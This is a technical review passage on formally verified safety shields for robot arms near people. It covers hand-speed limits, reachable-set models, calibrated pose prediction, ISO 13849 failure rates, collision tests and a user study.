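The hand speed figure of 1.6 metres per second comes from a 1935 experiment, according to *Evaluating the OSHA hand speed constant for stamping press applications* (2018) by Garnett, Davis and colleagues. A researcher named Löbl timed five men as they let go of a lever on a mock stamping press and reached for a target plate. The fastest of 79 trials averaged 1.58 metres per second, which Löbl rounded up. OSHA later adopted this speed for deciding where to place the start buttons on presses. American standards bodies then applied it to robots, according to Garnett's *Revisiting the OSHA Hand Speed Constant* (2017).

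Later experiments measured faster hand movements. Jensen, in *Two-Hand Actuator Placement for Power Press Operation* (2018), reanalysed measurements of 60 machine operators, who each made four quick reaches from a higher pair of buttons and four from a lower pair. Between 5% and 10% of reaches from the higher buttons were faster than 2.0 metres per second, compared with between 2% and 5% from the lower buttons. The fastest reach averaged 3.63 metres per second.

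Garnett and colleagues repeated the experiment with 60 students and a more precise tracking system. When participants reached from buttons at waist height, the 95th percentile speed was 1.51 metres per second, within the old constant of 1.6. From buttons at shoulder height it was 2.83, and fewer than one participant in ten stayed below 1.6. Those buttons were 53 centimetres above the target, so even a reach at 2.83 metres per second took nearly 0.2 seconds. These speeds are therefore averages over about as long as the robot took to stop in the braking example, not momentary peaks that a shield could ignore. In Garnett's dissertation, people who could start with their hands anywhere were faster still. A limit that covers 95% of people in their twenties would have to be between 3.5 and 3.9 metres per second.

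These figures may overstate the problem somewhat. The participants had practised and were reaching as fast as they could. Garnett and colleagues tracked the fingertip, which can move faster than the wrist, and SaRA's hand ball already includes room for the fingers. Jensen adds that nobody knows how often press operators make such reaches. The original investigators had concluded that protecting everyone would require assuming a speed of 3.0 metres per second, but at the distance required for that speed, operators would have to lean forward on every cycle, and some could not reach the press. Jensen therefore suggests choosing a speed that covers a stated share of reaches. That may be a sensible compromise for a press, but a shield with such a limit would not cover every possible movement.

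### Checking the models against real movement

Conformance checking tests a prediction by looking for movements that leave the predicted set. Pereira and Althoff ran this test on a public collection of motion recordings from Carnegie Mellon University. They first checked the three simple models, using limits measured in the punching and swinging experiment. In all 90 recordings that resembled work at a bench, the person stayed inside every predicted set. The person left the acceleration model's set in one of 32 basketball recordings and four of 13 recordings of other sports, but stayed inside the sets from the speed and limb-length models in all of them.

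Pereira and Althoff then tested the kinematic models on 289 recordings. Both models contained all 96 everyday movements, which included construction work and stumbling, though a few movements from sport, dance and acrobatics went outside the predicted positions. When they halved the speed and acceleration limits, some everyday movements did too, so the full limits were not excessive. They also tested a model that expanded the arm's outline at 1.6 metres per second, which failed in every category, including everyday movement. They did not test 2.0 metres per second, which would have added only two centimetres at the longest horizon of 50 milliseconds.

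Recordings contain only the movements people happened to make. In *Reachset Conformance Testing of Human Arms with a Biomechanical Model* (2018), Stark, Pereira and Althoff therefore searched for extreme movements using a simulated arm driven by 50 muscles. Switching each muscle fully on or off gives about a quadrillion combinations, so they sorted the muscles into ten groups, which leaves 1,024. They simulated every combination from several starting states, then used a random search to explore movements in which the muscles switch partway through.

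The only movements that fell outside the four-joint model were impossible. A healthy man's elbow stops bending at about 146 degrees, but in one of these movements it bent more than 175 degrees because the simulation let the flesh of the upper arm and forearm pass through each other. The search results are good evidence for the kinematic model, but a search cannot prove that no counterexample exists. This one also covered no more than 50 milliseconds, about a fifth of the horizon in the braking example.

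These checks support the formulas but not SaRA's limit of 2.0 metres per second, which is based on the standard. The models that passed used much higher limits. In Pereira and Althoff's technical report, the speed model's set for one arm averaged 8 cubic metres after 67 milliseconds, whereas a limit of 2.0 metres per second would give less than half a cubic metre. The larger volume implies that the hand's limit was at least 10 metres per second, which is plausible for a punch.

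### The cost of a higher limit

A higher limit extends the guarantee to more movements but makes the robot stop more often. The next table shows how the hand's ball in the braking example grows when only the assumed speed increases.

| Assumed hand speed | Where the figure comes from | Radius after 0.235 s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 m/s | Walking speed in ISO 13855 | 0.59 m |
| 2.0 m/s | SaRA, and upper limbs in ISO 13855 | 0.68 m |
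| 2.83 m/s | 95th percentile from shoulder-height buttons, Garnett and colleagues | 0.87 m |
| 3.63 m/s | Fastest reach in Jensen's data | 1.06 m |
| 3.9 m/s | Upper estimate for free hand positions, Garnett | 1.13 m |

Raising the speed limit from 2.0 to 3.9 metres per second makes the ball's volume more than four times as large. The limb-length model then becomes useful again, provided that the shoulder's limit stays at 2.0. If a person's upper arm and forearm together measure 0.57 metres and the arm is stretched out towards the robot, the speed model at 3.9 metres per second extends 1.70 metres from the shoulder, while the limb-length model stops at 1.25. Pereira and Althoff found the same effect with much higher limits. After 67 milliseconds, their limb-length set averaged 3.2 cubic metres, less than half the volume of the speed set.

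## Locating the person: sensor error and learned prediction

The sets in the previous section all start from a measured pose, the position of each of a person's joints at one moment. If a sensor places the wrist half a metre from its true position, the shield draws its ball around the wrong point and may approve a motion that hits the hand. The 2024 shield by Thumm and colleagues therefore assumes known upper limits on the error and delay of the pose measurement.

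Sensor error and delay both enlarge the set of positions the person could occupy. At 2 metres per second, every 10 milliseconds of delay adds 2 centimetres to the radius of each ball. In the braking example, motion capture with an error of 4 millimetres and a delay of 10 milliseconds gave the hand a ball with a radius of 0.68 metres. A camera system with an error of 5 centimetres and a delay of 66 milliseconds would increase the radius to 0.84 metres, mostly because of the longer delay, and nearly double the volume.

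### What each sensor provides

Schepp and colleagues tested SaRA with motion capture, in which fixed cameras follow markers on the person's body and software calculates the joint positions. Motion capture is fast and accurate, so it works well for testing a shield. In a factory, though, everyone near the robot would have to wear markers, and the system would miss a visitor without them.

SaRA accepts joint positions from any source, and the Munich group had already tried this kind of verification with light curtains, a Kinect camera and depth sensors. A light curtain needs no markers, but it detects only that something has interrupted a beam, so the shield must assume that it was a person who could since have moved in any direction. According to the 2026 paper on camera-based shields by Thumm and colleagues, industrial systems that monitor zones also treat every object in the zone as a person,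 and they enclose it in a cylinder as wide as a person's outstretched arms.

A depth camera measures the distance to each point in its image. A neural network finds the person's joints in the image, and the depth readings are used to locate them in the room. The person needs no special clothing or equipment and the camera is portable, but the error is much harder to bound. A network that is usually a few centimetres off may occasionally mistake the back of a chair for an elbow. Some earlier systems assumed a fixed maximum error.

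### When the sensor loses the person

A camera also loses sight of joints hidden behind the robot, a box or the person's own body. In *HumanHalo*, Schaefer, Oleynikova and colleagues (2025) fly a small drone near people and track their joints with a depth camera. When the tracker misses a joint, the software keeps its last position and enlarges its reachable set until the joint is seen again. If a wrist is assumed to move at up to 2 metres per second, losing sight of it for half a second would add a metre to the radius of its reachable set, and a nearby robot arm would probably stop.

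The drone stayed safe in eight trials of about a minute each, despite frequent dropouts. But it followed people at an average distance of 3.2 metres, which leaves far more room for error than a shared workbench does. The formal guarantee in *HumanHalo* also assumes exact measurements at every planning step, so it does not cover the dropouts.

Enlarging the set only works for a person the camera has already seen. Some planners for mobile robots and autonomous vehicles treat every hidden region as if an obstacle were about to leave it at top speed. The same rule would make an arm stop whenever a hidden corner was close enough for someone to reach out of it in time. Schepp and colleagues left occlusion to future work.

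A wrong detection is more dangerous than a missing one because it does not trigger the software to enlarge the set of places the person could be. The shield therefore needs a limit on how wrong a detected pose can be.

### Proving a limit on the error

For some objects, software can prove such a limit from a single image. In *Perception with Guarantees*, Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026) locate a camera relative to a flat target of known shape, such as the markings on a runway. Before operation, their program divides the camera positions and angles it considers into boxes. For each box, it computes an image that covers every pixel the target could occupy. When a real image arrives, the program discards the boxes that could not have produced it, then uses the corners of the target to narrow the rest. If the assumptions hold, the remaining set is certain to contain the camera's true position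 and angle.

In all 138 real images of a road sign, the computed set of poses contained the true one. With basic noise removal, the set covered about 1% of the range considered and took about two seconds per image to compute. The proof assumes that the target is clearly visible and is the only one in the image, that the camera detects its edges reliably, and that noise affects no more than a fixed number of pixels. Ladner and colleagues chose a limit of 1% of the image by looking at their recordings.

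The method cannot locate a wrist, because a person has no fixed outline. It is also too slow, since a hand moving at 2 metres per second covers 4 metres in two seconds. Near a robot arm, it might instead check the camera's position against a printed marker, because an error there shifts the measured position of every joint. The system still needs a neural network to find the joints, and nobody can currently prove that such a network is right about every image. Thumm and colleagues therefore replace the proven limit with a statistical one.

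### From camera images to calibrated balls

The 2026 system from Thumm and colleagues also predicts where the person will go and uses the forecast to determine which motions are safe, so they have to limit how often the forecast is wrong. *HumanHalo* uses such forecasts only to choose the drone's route, not in its safety constraint, so a bad forecast delays the drone but does not weaken the guarantee.

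Two cameras capture the person from different angles. In each image, a neural network called YOLO26 estimates the positions of 13 joints, along with a covariance matrix for each joint that describes how uncertain its position is in every direction. The software then triangulates each joint, finding the point in the room where the two cameras' lines of sight meet, and converts the two covariances into a three-dimensional one. A second network takes the last 50 poses and their covariances, which cover two seconds at 25 images a second, and predicts the next ten poses (0.4 seconds) and their covariances.

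The predicted covariances cannot be trusted as they stand, because the network may be too confident. Thumm and colleagues correct them with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses held-out data to size a set so that it contains the truth with a chosen probability. For each held-out example, they compute a nonconformity score:

- score = distance between the predicted and true positions ÷ √λ

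Here λ, the largest eigenvalue of the predicted covariance matrix, is the variance in the direction where the network is least certain. Its square root is the standard deviation in that direction. If the prediction is 6 centimetres off and the standard deviation is 2 centimetres, the score is 3.

They then sort the n scores from smallest to largest. If ε is the accepted probability of a miss, the threshold α is the score at position (1 − ε)(n + 1), rounded up. During operation, each predicted joint gets a ball:

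- centre: the predicted position
- radius: α · √λ

With α = 6 and a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, the radius is 12 centimetres. The radius grows with the network's predicted uncertainty. Thumm and colleagues set ε to 0.01%, which requires at least 9,999 held-out examples. They compute a separate α for each of the 13 joints at each of the ten time steps, 130 in all.

*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* by Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025) gives a short proof that this works. Suppose the new score and the n old ones are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to occur in any order. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so the chance that it is no larger than the k-th smallest old score is k/(n + 1). The choice of k makes this at least 1 − ε. The proof does not depend on how the network works or how its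 errors are distributed, so the balls are valid even for a poor network, though they are larger.

The arm rarely comes to rest exactly at a predicted time step. For a moment between two steps, the shield takes the ball from the earlier step and expands its radius at 2 metres per second for the time since that step. It then builds capsules from the balls, as SaRA does, and uses them in place of the worst-case speed sets.

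### Replacing unfamiliar inputs

Exchangeability fails when an image or a movement is unlike the calibration data. Thumm and colleagues therefore use each network's gradients to compute a score for how unfamiliar its input is. They set the thresholds so that the detector flags about 10% of ordinary inputs.

The motion network needs 50 valid poses in a row, so discarding every flagged pose would often leave it unable to run. Even if the detector flagged only 5% of poses, independently of one another, at least one of the last 50 would be missing 92.3% of the time. The software therefore replaces each flagged pose with the one it had predicted for that moment. It accepts a new motion prediction only if the whole sequence looks familiar and the last three poses came from real images. Otherwise, it continues with the old prediction, which becomes one step shorter with each image and runs out after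 0.4 seconds.

On recordings from Human3.6M, a public collection of human motion data, this reduced interruptions by 24%, from 16.6% to 12.6% of the time. An interruption here means that the software lacked enough valid recent poses to accept a new prediction, not that the robot stopped. The share of valid motion predictions rose from 69% to 75%, but the average prediction error also rose by 1.9%.

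The replacement also weakens the guarantee, because Thumm and colleagues did not calibrate the balls on reused predictions. They argue that an old prediction is more likely to resemble the calibration data than an unfamiliar image is. That seems reasonable if the detector notices unfamiliar images. It distinguished normal images from tiger pictures almost perfectly, but a worker in a bulky jacket would be a harder test. In the safety evaluation, filtering out flagged inputs removed only 2 of 436 prediction failures.

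The detector is also slow. The whole pipeline takes a median of 66 milliseconds on a powerful desktop computer, including 45 to score unfamiliarity, while a new image arrives every 40 milliseconds. A shield also needs a known maximum delay, not just a median, and Thumm and colleagues leave real-time guarantees to future work.

### Smaller sets, more misses

Thumm and colleagues compared four ways of computing the sets on Human3.6M. In this comparison, the speed model starts from a calibrated ball around each joint's last measured position. The uncalibrated version uses the network's covariances without adjusting them and assumes that the network's errors are normally distributed. A prediction fails if any joint is outside its ball at any of the ten steps.

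| | Median volume | 95th percentile volume | Failed predictions, upper bound | Dangerous failures per hour, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed model | 0.686 m³ | 3.24 m³ | 0.29% | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Calibrated for each joint and step | 0.090 m³ | 0.65 m³ | 1.3% | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Calibrated for the whole motion | 0.413 m³ | 6.35 m³ | 0.046% | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Uncalibrated | 0.011 m³ | 0.17 m³ | 18% | 1.6 × 10⁻² |

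The main method's median volume is 7.6 times smaller than the speed model's. For a single ball, this reduces the radius from about 55 to 28 centimetres, so the arm could work roughly 27 centimetres closer to the person. The improvement does not come from unusually accurate prediction. At 0.4 seconds, the network's average error was 69 millimetres, compared with 57 to 59 for several published models, though those models predict more joints.

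The smaller balls also miss more often. A joint was outside its ball in 0.016% of cases, slightly above the 0.01% target and about 30 times as often as with the speed model. The speed model also missed some joints, even though Thumm and colleagues had removed all movements faster than 2 metres per second from the test. Those misses must come from errors in the measured starting pose, which a worst-case model of movement does not protect against. Without the fast movements, the test also did not cover the quickest reaches that Jensen and Garnett measured.

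Each ball has a 99.99% chance of containing its joint at a given step, but each prediction has 130 balls. If their misses never coincided, at least one ball would miss in 1.3% of predictions. The whole-motion version takes the largest of the 130 scores in each calibration example and sets a single threshold from those, so its guarantee applies to all joints at all steps together. The median volume is still smaller than the speed model's, but the largest sets are about twice as large, so an arm might stop more often when the network is unsure.

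### What performance level d requires

The last column of the table relates to ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls. It rates safety functions from performance level a, the lowest, to e. A designer determines the required level from how badly the machine could injure someone, how often people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. Robots that work with people commonly need level d, which allows a dangerous failure rate between one in ten million hours and one in a million hours. The 2023 edition calls this rate the average frequency of a dangerous failure per hour, according to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023).

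The result of 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ falls just within this range. Thumm and colleagues call it necessary but not sufficient for level d, because the standard also sets requirements for the design of the control system. According to a guide by IFA (2017), the research institute of the German Social Accident Insurance, these include reliable components, automatic fault detection, and protection against a single cause, such as overheating, that disables two channels at once. The designer must also prevent design and software faults. In the standard's Category 3, no single fault may disable the safety function. The camera system has only one channel, so it cannot meet this requirement on its own.

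The standard's preferred method is to add up the failure rates of all the subsystems, so 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ leaves only 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ of the allowed total for hardware faults in the camera, computer and brakes. DGUV notes that the standard's software section contains no specific requirements for artificial intelligence, so it gives little guidance on the neural networks.

### Bounding a rate of one in a million hours

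Nobody could establish such a rate by watching a robot. With no failures at all, an observer would need about 12 million hours, or nearly 1,400 years, to show with 99.999% confidence that the rate is below 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Thumm and colleagues shorten this by splitting a dangerous failure into two events. The prediction has to fail, and the arm then has to touch the person during a motion that the shield approved. The bound is the product of three numbers:

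- checks per hour: 3,600 seconds ÷ 0.004 seconds = 900,000
- chance that a prediction fails: at most 0.013
- chance that a failed prediction leads to contact: at most 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹

They estimated the chance of a failed prediction from the test recordings. Neighbouring examples share 49 of their 50 input poses, so one awkward movement can cause a long run of failures. These failures are not independent evidence, so the calculation uses a lower example count the more strongly the failures cluster.

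To estimate the chance of contact, a simulation placed the person from the failed predictions at random positions and angles within 10 metres of a robot, at random moments of a recorded pick-and-place motion. The arm touched the person four times in 265 billion placements, a rate of 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹. The upper bound at the required confidence is about five times higher. A real robot would need around 23 million hours to produce as many failed predictions.

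The simulation can generate any number of placements, but its failures all come from the same few hundred failed predictions, recorded from one test subject and each replayed about 600 million times. The 99.999% confidence covers chance variation in the placements and in how often predictions fail, but not types of error that never occurred in the recordings, such as a tracker confusing two people.

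The bound also depends on how much time people spend near the arm. In the simulation, a person was in the robot's workspace for 2.3 minutes per hour. If contacts rise in proportion, working there for half of every hour would raise the bound to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, well outside level d. Thumm and colleagues also tested the system on a real arm, which stopped before the person could reach it in every test. That setup used a depth camera instead of the two cameras in Human3.6M, so the calculated bound does not apply to it.

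### New people and people who react

The calibration data came from half the recordings of a single person. Thousands of examples from one person show how that person's movements vary, but they are weak evidence of how people differ. The movements of a new worker with an unusual build or gait are not exchangeable with the calibration data. Thumm and colleagues plan to evaluate the failure rate on a larger and more diverse set of recordings.

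Even a large collection would not solve the problem if the people in it were not working with a robot. Huang and colleagues note that people adjust to what a robot does, so each new robot plan changes the distribution of human movement and can invalidate sets calibrated in advance. Someone may pull a hand away from an approaching robot arm or reach out to steady the object it is holding. The placement simulation omits these reactions because the recorded person moves the same way wherever the robot is.

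Huang and colleagues address this for mobile robots in crowds. Their program makes a plan, simulates how pedestrians would respond, recalibrates the prediction sets on the simulated responses, and revises the plan. It repeats these steps until the plan and the sets stop changing. The guarantee therefore depends on how well the simulated pedestrians, who follow a simple rule for avoiding collisions while walking, match real ones. An equivalent for robot arms would need a realistic model of how people move their hands around a moving machine.

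Thumm and colleagues also assume that exactly one person is present throughout the observed and predicted movement. If that person leaves, the software treats the empty image as unfamiliar and keeps using its old prediction until that prediction runs out. The network uses two seconds of past movement, which it doesn't have for someone who has just arrived, and a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 3.2 metres in that time. For newcomers, a shield could fall back on the speed model, which needs only one measured pose.

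## Testing the trajectory and switching to the stop

By this stage of a cycle, the shield has a monitored trajectory for the arm and a set of balls and capsules for the person. It works out the space the arm will pass through and compares it with the balls and capsules.

### The space the arm passes through

An engineer encloses each link of the arm in a capsule that moves with it. For every monitored trajectory, the shield then needs a larger capsule that covers the link's whole movement. Beckert and colleagues build it from the two ends of the link capsule's axis:

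1. Calculate where each end is at the beginning and at the end of the monitored trajectory.
2. Place a ball at each of these positions, with the link's radius plus a margin for the curve of the path.
3. For each end, enclose its two balls in one larger ball.
4. Enclose the two larger balls in a capsule.

The margin is necessary because the ends move along curves, while the construction only covers the straight line between two positions. Let α be the largest second derivative of an end's position with respect to the path clock, and Δs the amount by which the clock advances. Beckert and colleagues prove that the end never strays from the straight line by more than:

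- margin = α · Δs² / 8

In the braking example, the gripper moves at 2 rad/s on a circle with a radius of 0.7 metres, so α is 0.7 × 2² = 2.8 m/s². The clock slows from its normal rate to zero over 0.225 seconds and advances by 0.1125 seconds in that time. The margin is therefore about 4 millimetres. The third step wastes more space, because a ball that covers 16 centimetres of travel bulges by 8 centimetres on each side of the path. Pereira, Baumann and colleagues, in *Improving Efficiency of Human-Robot Coexistence while Guaranteeing Safety*, suggest dividing a long trajectory into sections, which reduces both the margin and the bulge. A section half as long needs a quarter of the margin.

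The capsules must also allow for tracking error. Thumm and Althoff assumed that the arm follows its trajectory exactly, and referred readers to Pereira and Althoff's 2015 controller for handling deviations. That method starts from the largest torque error that uncertain masses and friction could cause. It computes every combination of joint angles and speeds the arm could have while its feedback loop corrects the error, and converts the result into a volume for each link. The position error caused by a joint grows with distance from that joint. If a joint is off by 0.01 radians, a gripper 0.7 metres away is off by 7 millimetres, and the errors of several joints can add up.

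### Comparing two capsules

A capsule contains every point within a distance r of a line segment, its axis. Two capsules with radii r₁ and r₂ overlap exactly when:

- shortest distance between the axes ≤ r₁ + r₂

A ball is a capsule whose axis is a single point, so the same test works for the head, hands and feet. To find the shortest distance between two axes, the program describes a point on each axis by a number from 0 at one end to 1 at the other, and solves for the pair of numbers that gives the closest points. If either number is outside this range, the program uses the nearest end of that axis instead and adjusts the point on the other axis.

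Beckert and colleagues chose capsules because the calculation then takes a fixed number of steps. Comparing shapes that fit the arm more closely requires a search that repeats until it converges. The shield has a deadline in every cycle, so the maximum time its test can take must be known in advance.

The shield makes this comparison for every link and every body part. It also divides the monitored trajectory into intervals, because the arm and the person can only collide if they are in the same place at the same time. If Rᵢ is the reachable occupancy of link i and Hⱼ that of body part j, the condition given by Thumm and colleagues for avoiding all contact is:

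- Rᵢ([tₐ, tₐ₊₁]) ∩ Hⱼ([tₐ, tₐ₊₁]) = ∅ for every interval a, every link i and every body part j

The shield rejects the whole monitored trajectory if any link shares a point with any body part during any interval. For an arm with seven capsules and a person with 14 body parts, it makes up to 98 comparisons per interval.

Under SaRA's rule, a planned motion passes the check if it avoids at least one model's set of positions a person could reach. Schepp and colleagues apply this rule to each time interval separately, so a motion can pass using the acceleration model for the first few hundredths of a second and the speed model for the rest.

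### The braking example with a gripper

Suppose the gripper fits inside a ball with a radius of 0.10 metres and is moving straight towards a hand. By the end of the stop, the gripper has travelled 0.16 metres and the radius of the hand's ball has grown to 0.68 metres. The wrist must therefore be more than 0.16 + 0.10 + 0.68 = 0.94 metres from the centre of the gripper when braking begins. Dividing the stop into intervals does not change this distance, because the gripper is closest and the hand's ball is largest at the end of the stop.

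Dividing the horizon into intervals does help when the gripper is moving away from the hand. Suppose the wrist is 0.70 metres behind the gripper. If the shield tests the whole horizon as one set, it compares the gripper's first position with the hand's last and largest ball. The two radii add up to 0.78 metres, so the sets overlap and the motion fails the test. But the hand could only reach the edge of that ball 0.225 seconds after the gripper had started to move away.

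The next table shows the same stop tested in three intervals. It leaves out tracking error and the small margin for the curve of the path.

| Time since braking began | Nearest part of the gripper to the measured wrist position | Largest radius of the hand's ball | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.075 s | 0.60 m | 0.38 m | 0.22 m |
| 0.075 to 0.150 s | 0.69 m | 0.53 m | 0.16 m |
| 0.150 to 0.225 s | 0.74 m | 0.68 m | 0.06 m |

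The motion passes because there is a gap in every interval. With three intervals, the wrist can be as close as 0.64 metres behind the gripper. More intervals would add comparisons and, however many were used, could only reduce this distance to 0.62 metres.

### The switching rule

In each cycle, from tₖ to tₖ₊₁, the shield does the following:

1. It sends the motors the next command from the current plan, which has already passed the test.
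2. It reads the latest measurement of the person.
3. It plans the next monitored trajectory, with a step from tₖ₊₁ to tₖ₊₂ and a stop from then on.
4. It computes the arm's and the person's reachable occupancies up to the end of that stop and compares them.
5. If the new trajectory passes before tₖ₊₁, it becomes the current plan. Otherwise, the shield keeps the old plan.

The old plan contains only one step before its stop begins, and the arm has completed that step by tₖ₊₁, so keeping the old plan means braking. Pereira and colleagues also let the arm brake if a sensor malfunctions or the perception software cannot confirm that it has detected everyone nearby.

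Thumm and Althoff illustrate the rule with an arm whose policy changes its goal partway through. Each row of the table covers one cycle.

| Cycle | What the arm does | What the shield tests meanwhile | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| t₀ to t₁ | Moves towards the first goal | A step towards the first goal from t₁, then a stop | Fails |
| t₁ to t₂ | Brakes | A step towards the first goal from t₂, then a stop | Passes |
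| t₂ to t₃ | Resumes its motion towards the first goal | A step towards the new goal from t₃, then a stop | Fails |
| t₃ to t₄ | Brakes on the path to the first goal | A step towards the new goal from t₄, then a stop | Passes |
| t₄ to t₅ | Moves towards the new goal | The next step towards the new goal, then a stop | |

Between t₃ and t₄, the arm brakes along its old path, even though the policy has already chosen a new goal, because the shield has verified no other stop. The shield plans the motion to the new goal from the state the braking arm will reach at t₄, so the arm can change direction without stopping first.

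### Why the arm does not jerk

A single failed test has almost no visible effect, because a complete stop from 2 rad/s takes about 56 cycles of 4 milliseconds. With Thumm and Althoff's limits, a joint that starts to brake loses only about 0.003 rad/s in the first cycle, and the arm speeds up again if the next test passes.

When a person stays at the edge of the safe distance, the test alternates rapidly between passing and failing, and the arm settles at a speed from which it can only just stop in time. Beckert and colleagues recorded this on a real arm. The gap between the two predicted occupancies stayed close to zero for about a second and a half while the arm moved more slowly than planned. The switching did not make the arm shake, because only the jerk changes abruptly, and it stays within its limit.

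Recovery, like braking, needs spare acceleration, and without it the planner may find no recovery manoeuvre. Pereira and colleagues therefore let the shield try a series of lower speeds, each a fraction of the planned speed, until one passes.

### Testing two conditions at once

The same loop can enforce more than one safety condition, which partly addresses the problem of hands that move faster than the assumed limit. Beckert and colleagues first required the arm to be at rest before a person moving at up to 1.6 metres per second could reach it. Someone moving faster could reach the arm before it stopped. When they replaced the limit with the much larger sets that cover every movement observed in their experiments, a person had to stand two to three metres away to avoid slowing the arm.

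They then combined the two. The arm still had to stop before a person moving at up to 1.6 metres per second could touch it. If the person moved faster, every point on the arm had to be below a chosen speed by the time contact was possible, and they tried 0.25 and 0.1 metres per second. The second condition needs a shorter look-ahead because the shield only has to predict until the arm is slow enough. In the braking example, the gripper drops below 0.25 metres per second 0.18 seconds into the 0.225-second stop.

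In these trials, the first condition usually determined how the arm behaved, and the second slowed it further only when someone was close and the arm was moving fast. Together, the two conditions limit the speed of a collision with an unusually fast hand but do not prevent the collision.

### Why the shield runs faster than the policy

Each check adds two cycles to the horizon. If the shield ran at the policy's rate of five cycles a second, those two cycles would take 0.4 seconds, and a hand moving at 2 metres per second would travel 80 centimetres in that time. At 250 cycles a second it would travel 1.6 centimetres, and at 1,000 it would travel 4 millimetres, so most of the benefit comes from reaching a few hundred cycles a second.

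A policy that processes camera images could not easily run at such rates. It also has little need to, because decisions such as which block to pick up remain useful for a fifth of a second or more.

The shield's geometry takes much less time to compute. Thumm and Althoff's verification step takes 0.5 milliseconds on average, an eighth of its 4-millisecond cycle. In the later comparison by Thumm and colleagues, a shield that prevents all contact took 0.15 milliseconds on a laptop processor, and their own shield, which also allows weak contact, took 0.41. They ran both on a real arm with a 6-millisecond cycle. Römer and colleagues' check takes 0.2 milliseconds of a 1-millisecond cycle. These are averages, and an occasional check may take much longer. A late result makes the arm brake for at least one cycle, which slows it a little but does not make it less safe.

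A fast shield still depends on its sensors. Pereira and colleagues allowed 12 milliseconds for delays in their system:

- 5 milliseconds for the tracking software
- 4 milliseconds between camera frames
- 2 milliseconds for the control cycle
- 1 millisecond for transmission

The control cycle accounts for only 2 of the 12 milliseconds. With a camera that takes 25 images a second, a shield running at 1,000 cycles a second would test about 40 trajectories against each image.

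### Working beside a shielded arm

Pereira and colleagues tested how the switching rule affects people who work near the robot over several days. They recruited 28 volunteers aged 22 to 30 with little or no experience of robots, none of them from a factory workforce. Each volunteer assembled a children's jigsaw puzzle at a table outside the robot's workspace. The pieces lay at the base of the robot, so the volunteer had to walk up to the moving arm and fetch them one at a time. Each volunteer did the task 12 times, in three sessions on non-consecutive days.

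The researchers randomly assigned 15 people to an arm with the shield and 13 to an arm with a static virtual cage. The cage was a box around the arm's whole workspace with an added safety distance of 37 centimetres, and the arm stopped whenever a marker on the person's body entered the box. Both systems used the same arm, motion capture system, braking manoeuvre and assumed hand speed of 2 metres per second. The experimenter who dealt with the volunteers did not know which system each person had.

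The researchers measured the robot's idle time by subtracting the planned duration of its movements from their actual duration. Idle time therefore includes time lost to slowing down as well as time spent standing still.

| Median | Shield | Static virtual cage |
|---|---|---|
| Robot idle time, first session | 37.1 s | 59.5 s |
| Robot idle time, last session | 35.1 s | 55.5 s |
| Robot idle time, all sessions | 36.2 s | 56.6 s |
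| Time to finish the puzzle, all sessions | 137.4 s | 128.5 s |

Across all sessions, the shield reduced idle time by 36%. Judging by the medians, the arm lost about a quarter of its working time with the shield and 44% with the cage. The advantage hardly changed between the first and last sessions, so it did not depend on people being new to the task. The difference in how long the volunteers took was not statistically significant.

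Some of the benefit may have come from how the volunteers behaved. One volunteer who worked with the shielded arm reported watching which side it moved to and taking pieces from the other side. This would not have helped with the cage, which stopped the arm wherever the person stood inside the cage.

The 36% applies only to this task and baseline. Precise motion capture allowed the virtual cage to be small, which made it more efficient than most real barriers. The shield might therefore save more compared with a fence or a light curtain, but it would save less in a job where people rarely approach the arm. The arm was small and slow, with a top speed of 0.43 metres per second at the tool, and could not clamp anyone during its movements.

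After the first trial, the volunteers with the shield and those with the cage felt about equally safe. Both groups felt safer by the end, but the cage group then felt significantly safer than the shield group, even though the shield was the more efficient system. Six of the 15 people with the shield agreed that they needed more time to adapt to the robot, compared with one of the 13 with the cage. Answers to the questions about comfort, satisfaction and general trust were too inconsistent to use.

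Pereira and colleagues suggest that the cage felt safer because it stopped the arm earlier and further away. More practice might narrow the difference, since the people with the shield came to understand the arm's movements better over the three days. A light or display that shows when the arm is slowing down for someone might also help. Braking more gently would look less threatening, but the arm would have to start slowing down sooner and would lose some of the time the shield had saved.

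## Allowing contact that is too weak to injure

A shield that stops the arm before every possible touch prevents it from placing an object in someone's hand. SaRA's ball around the hand always has a radius of more than 0.2 metres, and a moving gripper must stay outside it. The person can take the object from a stationary arm, but the arm must then wait until the hand has withdrawn. The same rule prevents an arm from bringing a fork to someone's mouth and repeatedly halts an arm that shares a table with a worker.

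Thumm and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which arms that stopped after detecting a collision reacted too slowly to reduce the peak force much. The peak occurs in the transient phase, which covers the first half second of the collision. In the quasi-static phase that follows, the arm may keep pressing.

Their 2024 framework, SARA shield, therefore ensures that the arm is slow enough by the time contact becomes possible. It computes the person's reachable sets with the same method as SaRA, assuming that the person moves at no more than 1.6 metres per second. It changes only the test used in the earlier shields and keeps their monitored trajectory, braking along the path and switching rule.

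### The relaxed safety condition

How slow the arm must be depends on whether the body part can move away. In constrained contact, the arm clamps the body part against something. In unconstrained contact, the body part can recoil, so it can withstand a harder impact from a sharp object. For every link, body part and time interval, SARA shield requires one of the following:

- The reachable occupancies of the link and the body part do not overlap.
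- They overlap, but the arm cannot clamp the body part, and the link's kinetic energy is below the limit for unconstrained contact.
- They overlap and the arm might clamp the body part, but the link's kinetic energy is below the limit for constrained contact.

Thumm and colleagues illustrate the condition with an arm that slows down during its monitored trajectory. The gripper's energy falls below the limit for unconstrained contact before its occupancy meets the person's, so this is acceptable. The person's occupancy then also reaches the table while the gripper's energy is still above the limit for constrained contact, and the test fails. The energy drops below that limit a moment later, but the shield still rejects the whole trajectory.

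Beckert and colleagues had allowed contact below a fixed speed, but only with people who moved faster than assumed. SARA shield allows it with everyone and adjusts the limit to the body part, the shape of the link and the type of contact.

### Ruling out clamping

An arm can clamp a body part against its surroundings or between two of its own links. The designer models tables, walls and other large fixed objects as shapes with flat faces. During the interval, the arm can clamp a hand against the table only if the hand can reach the table, and between two links only if the hand can reach both.

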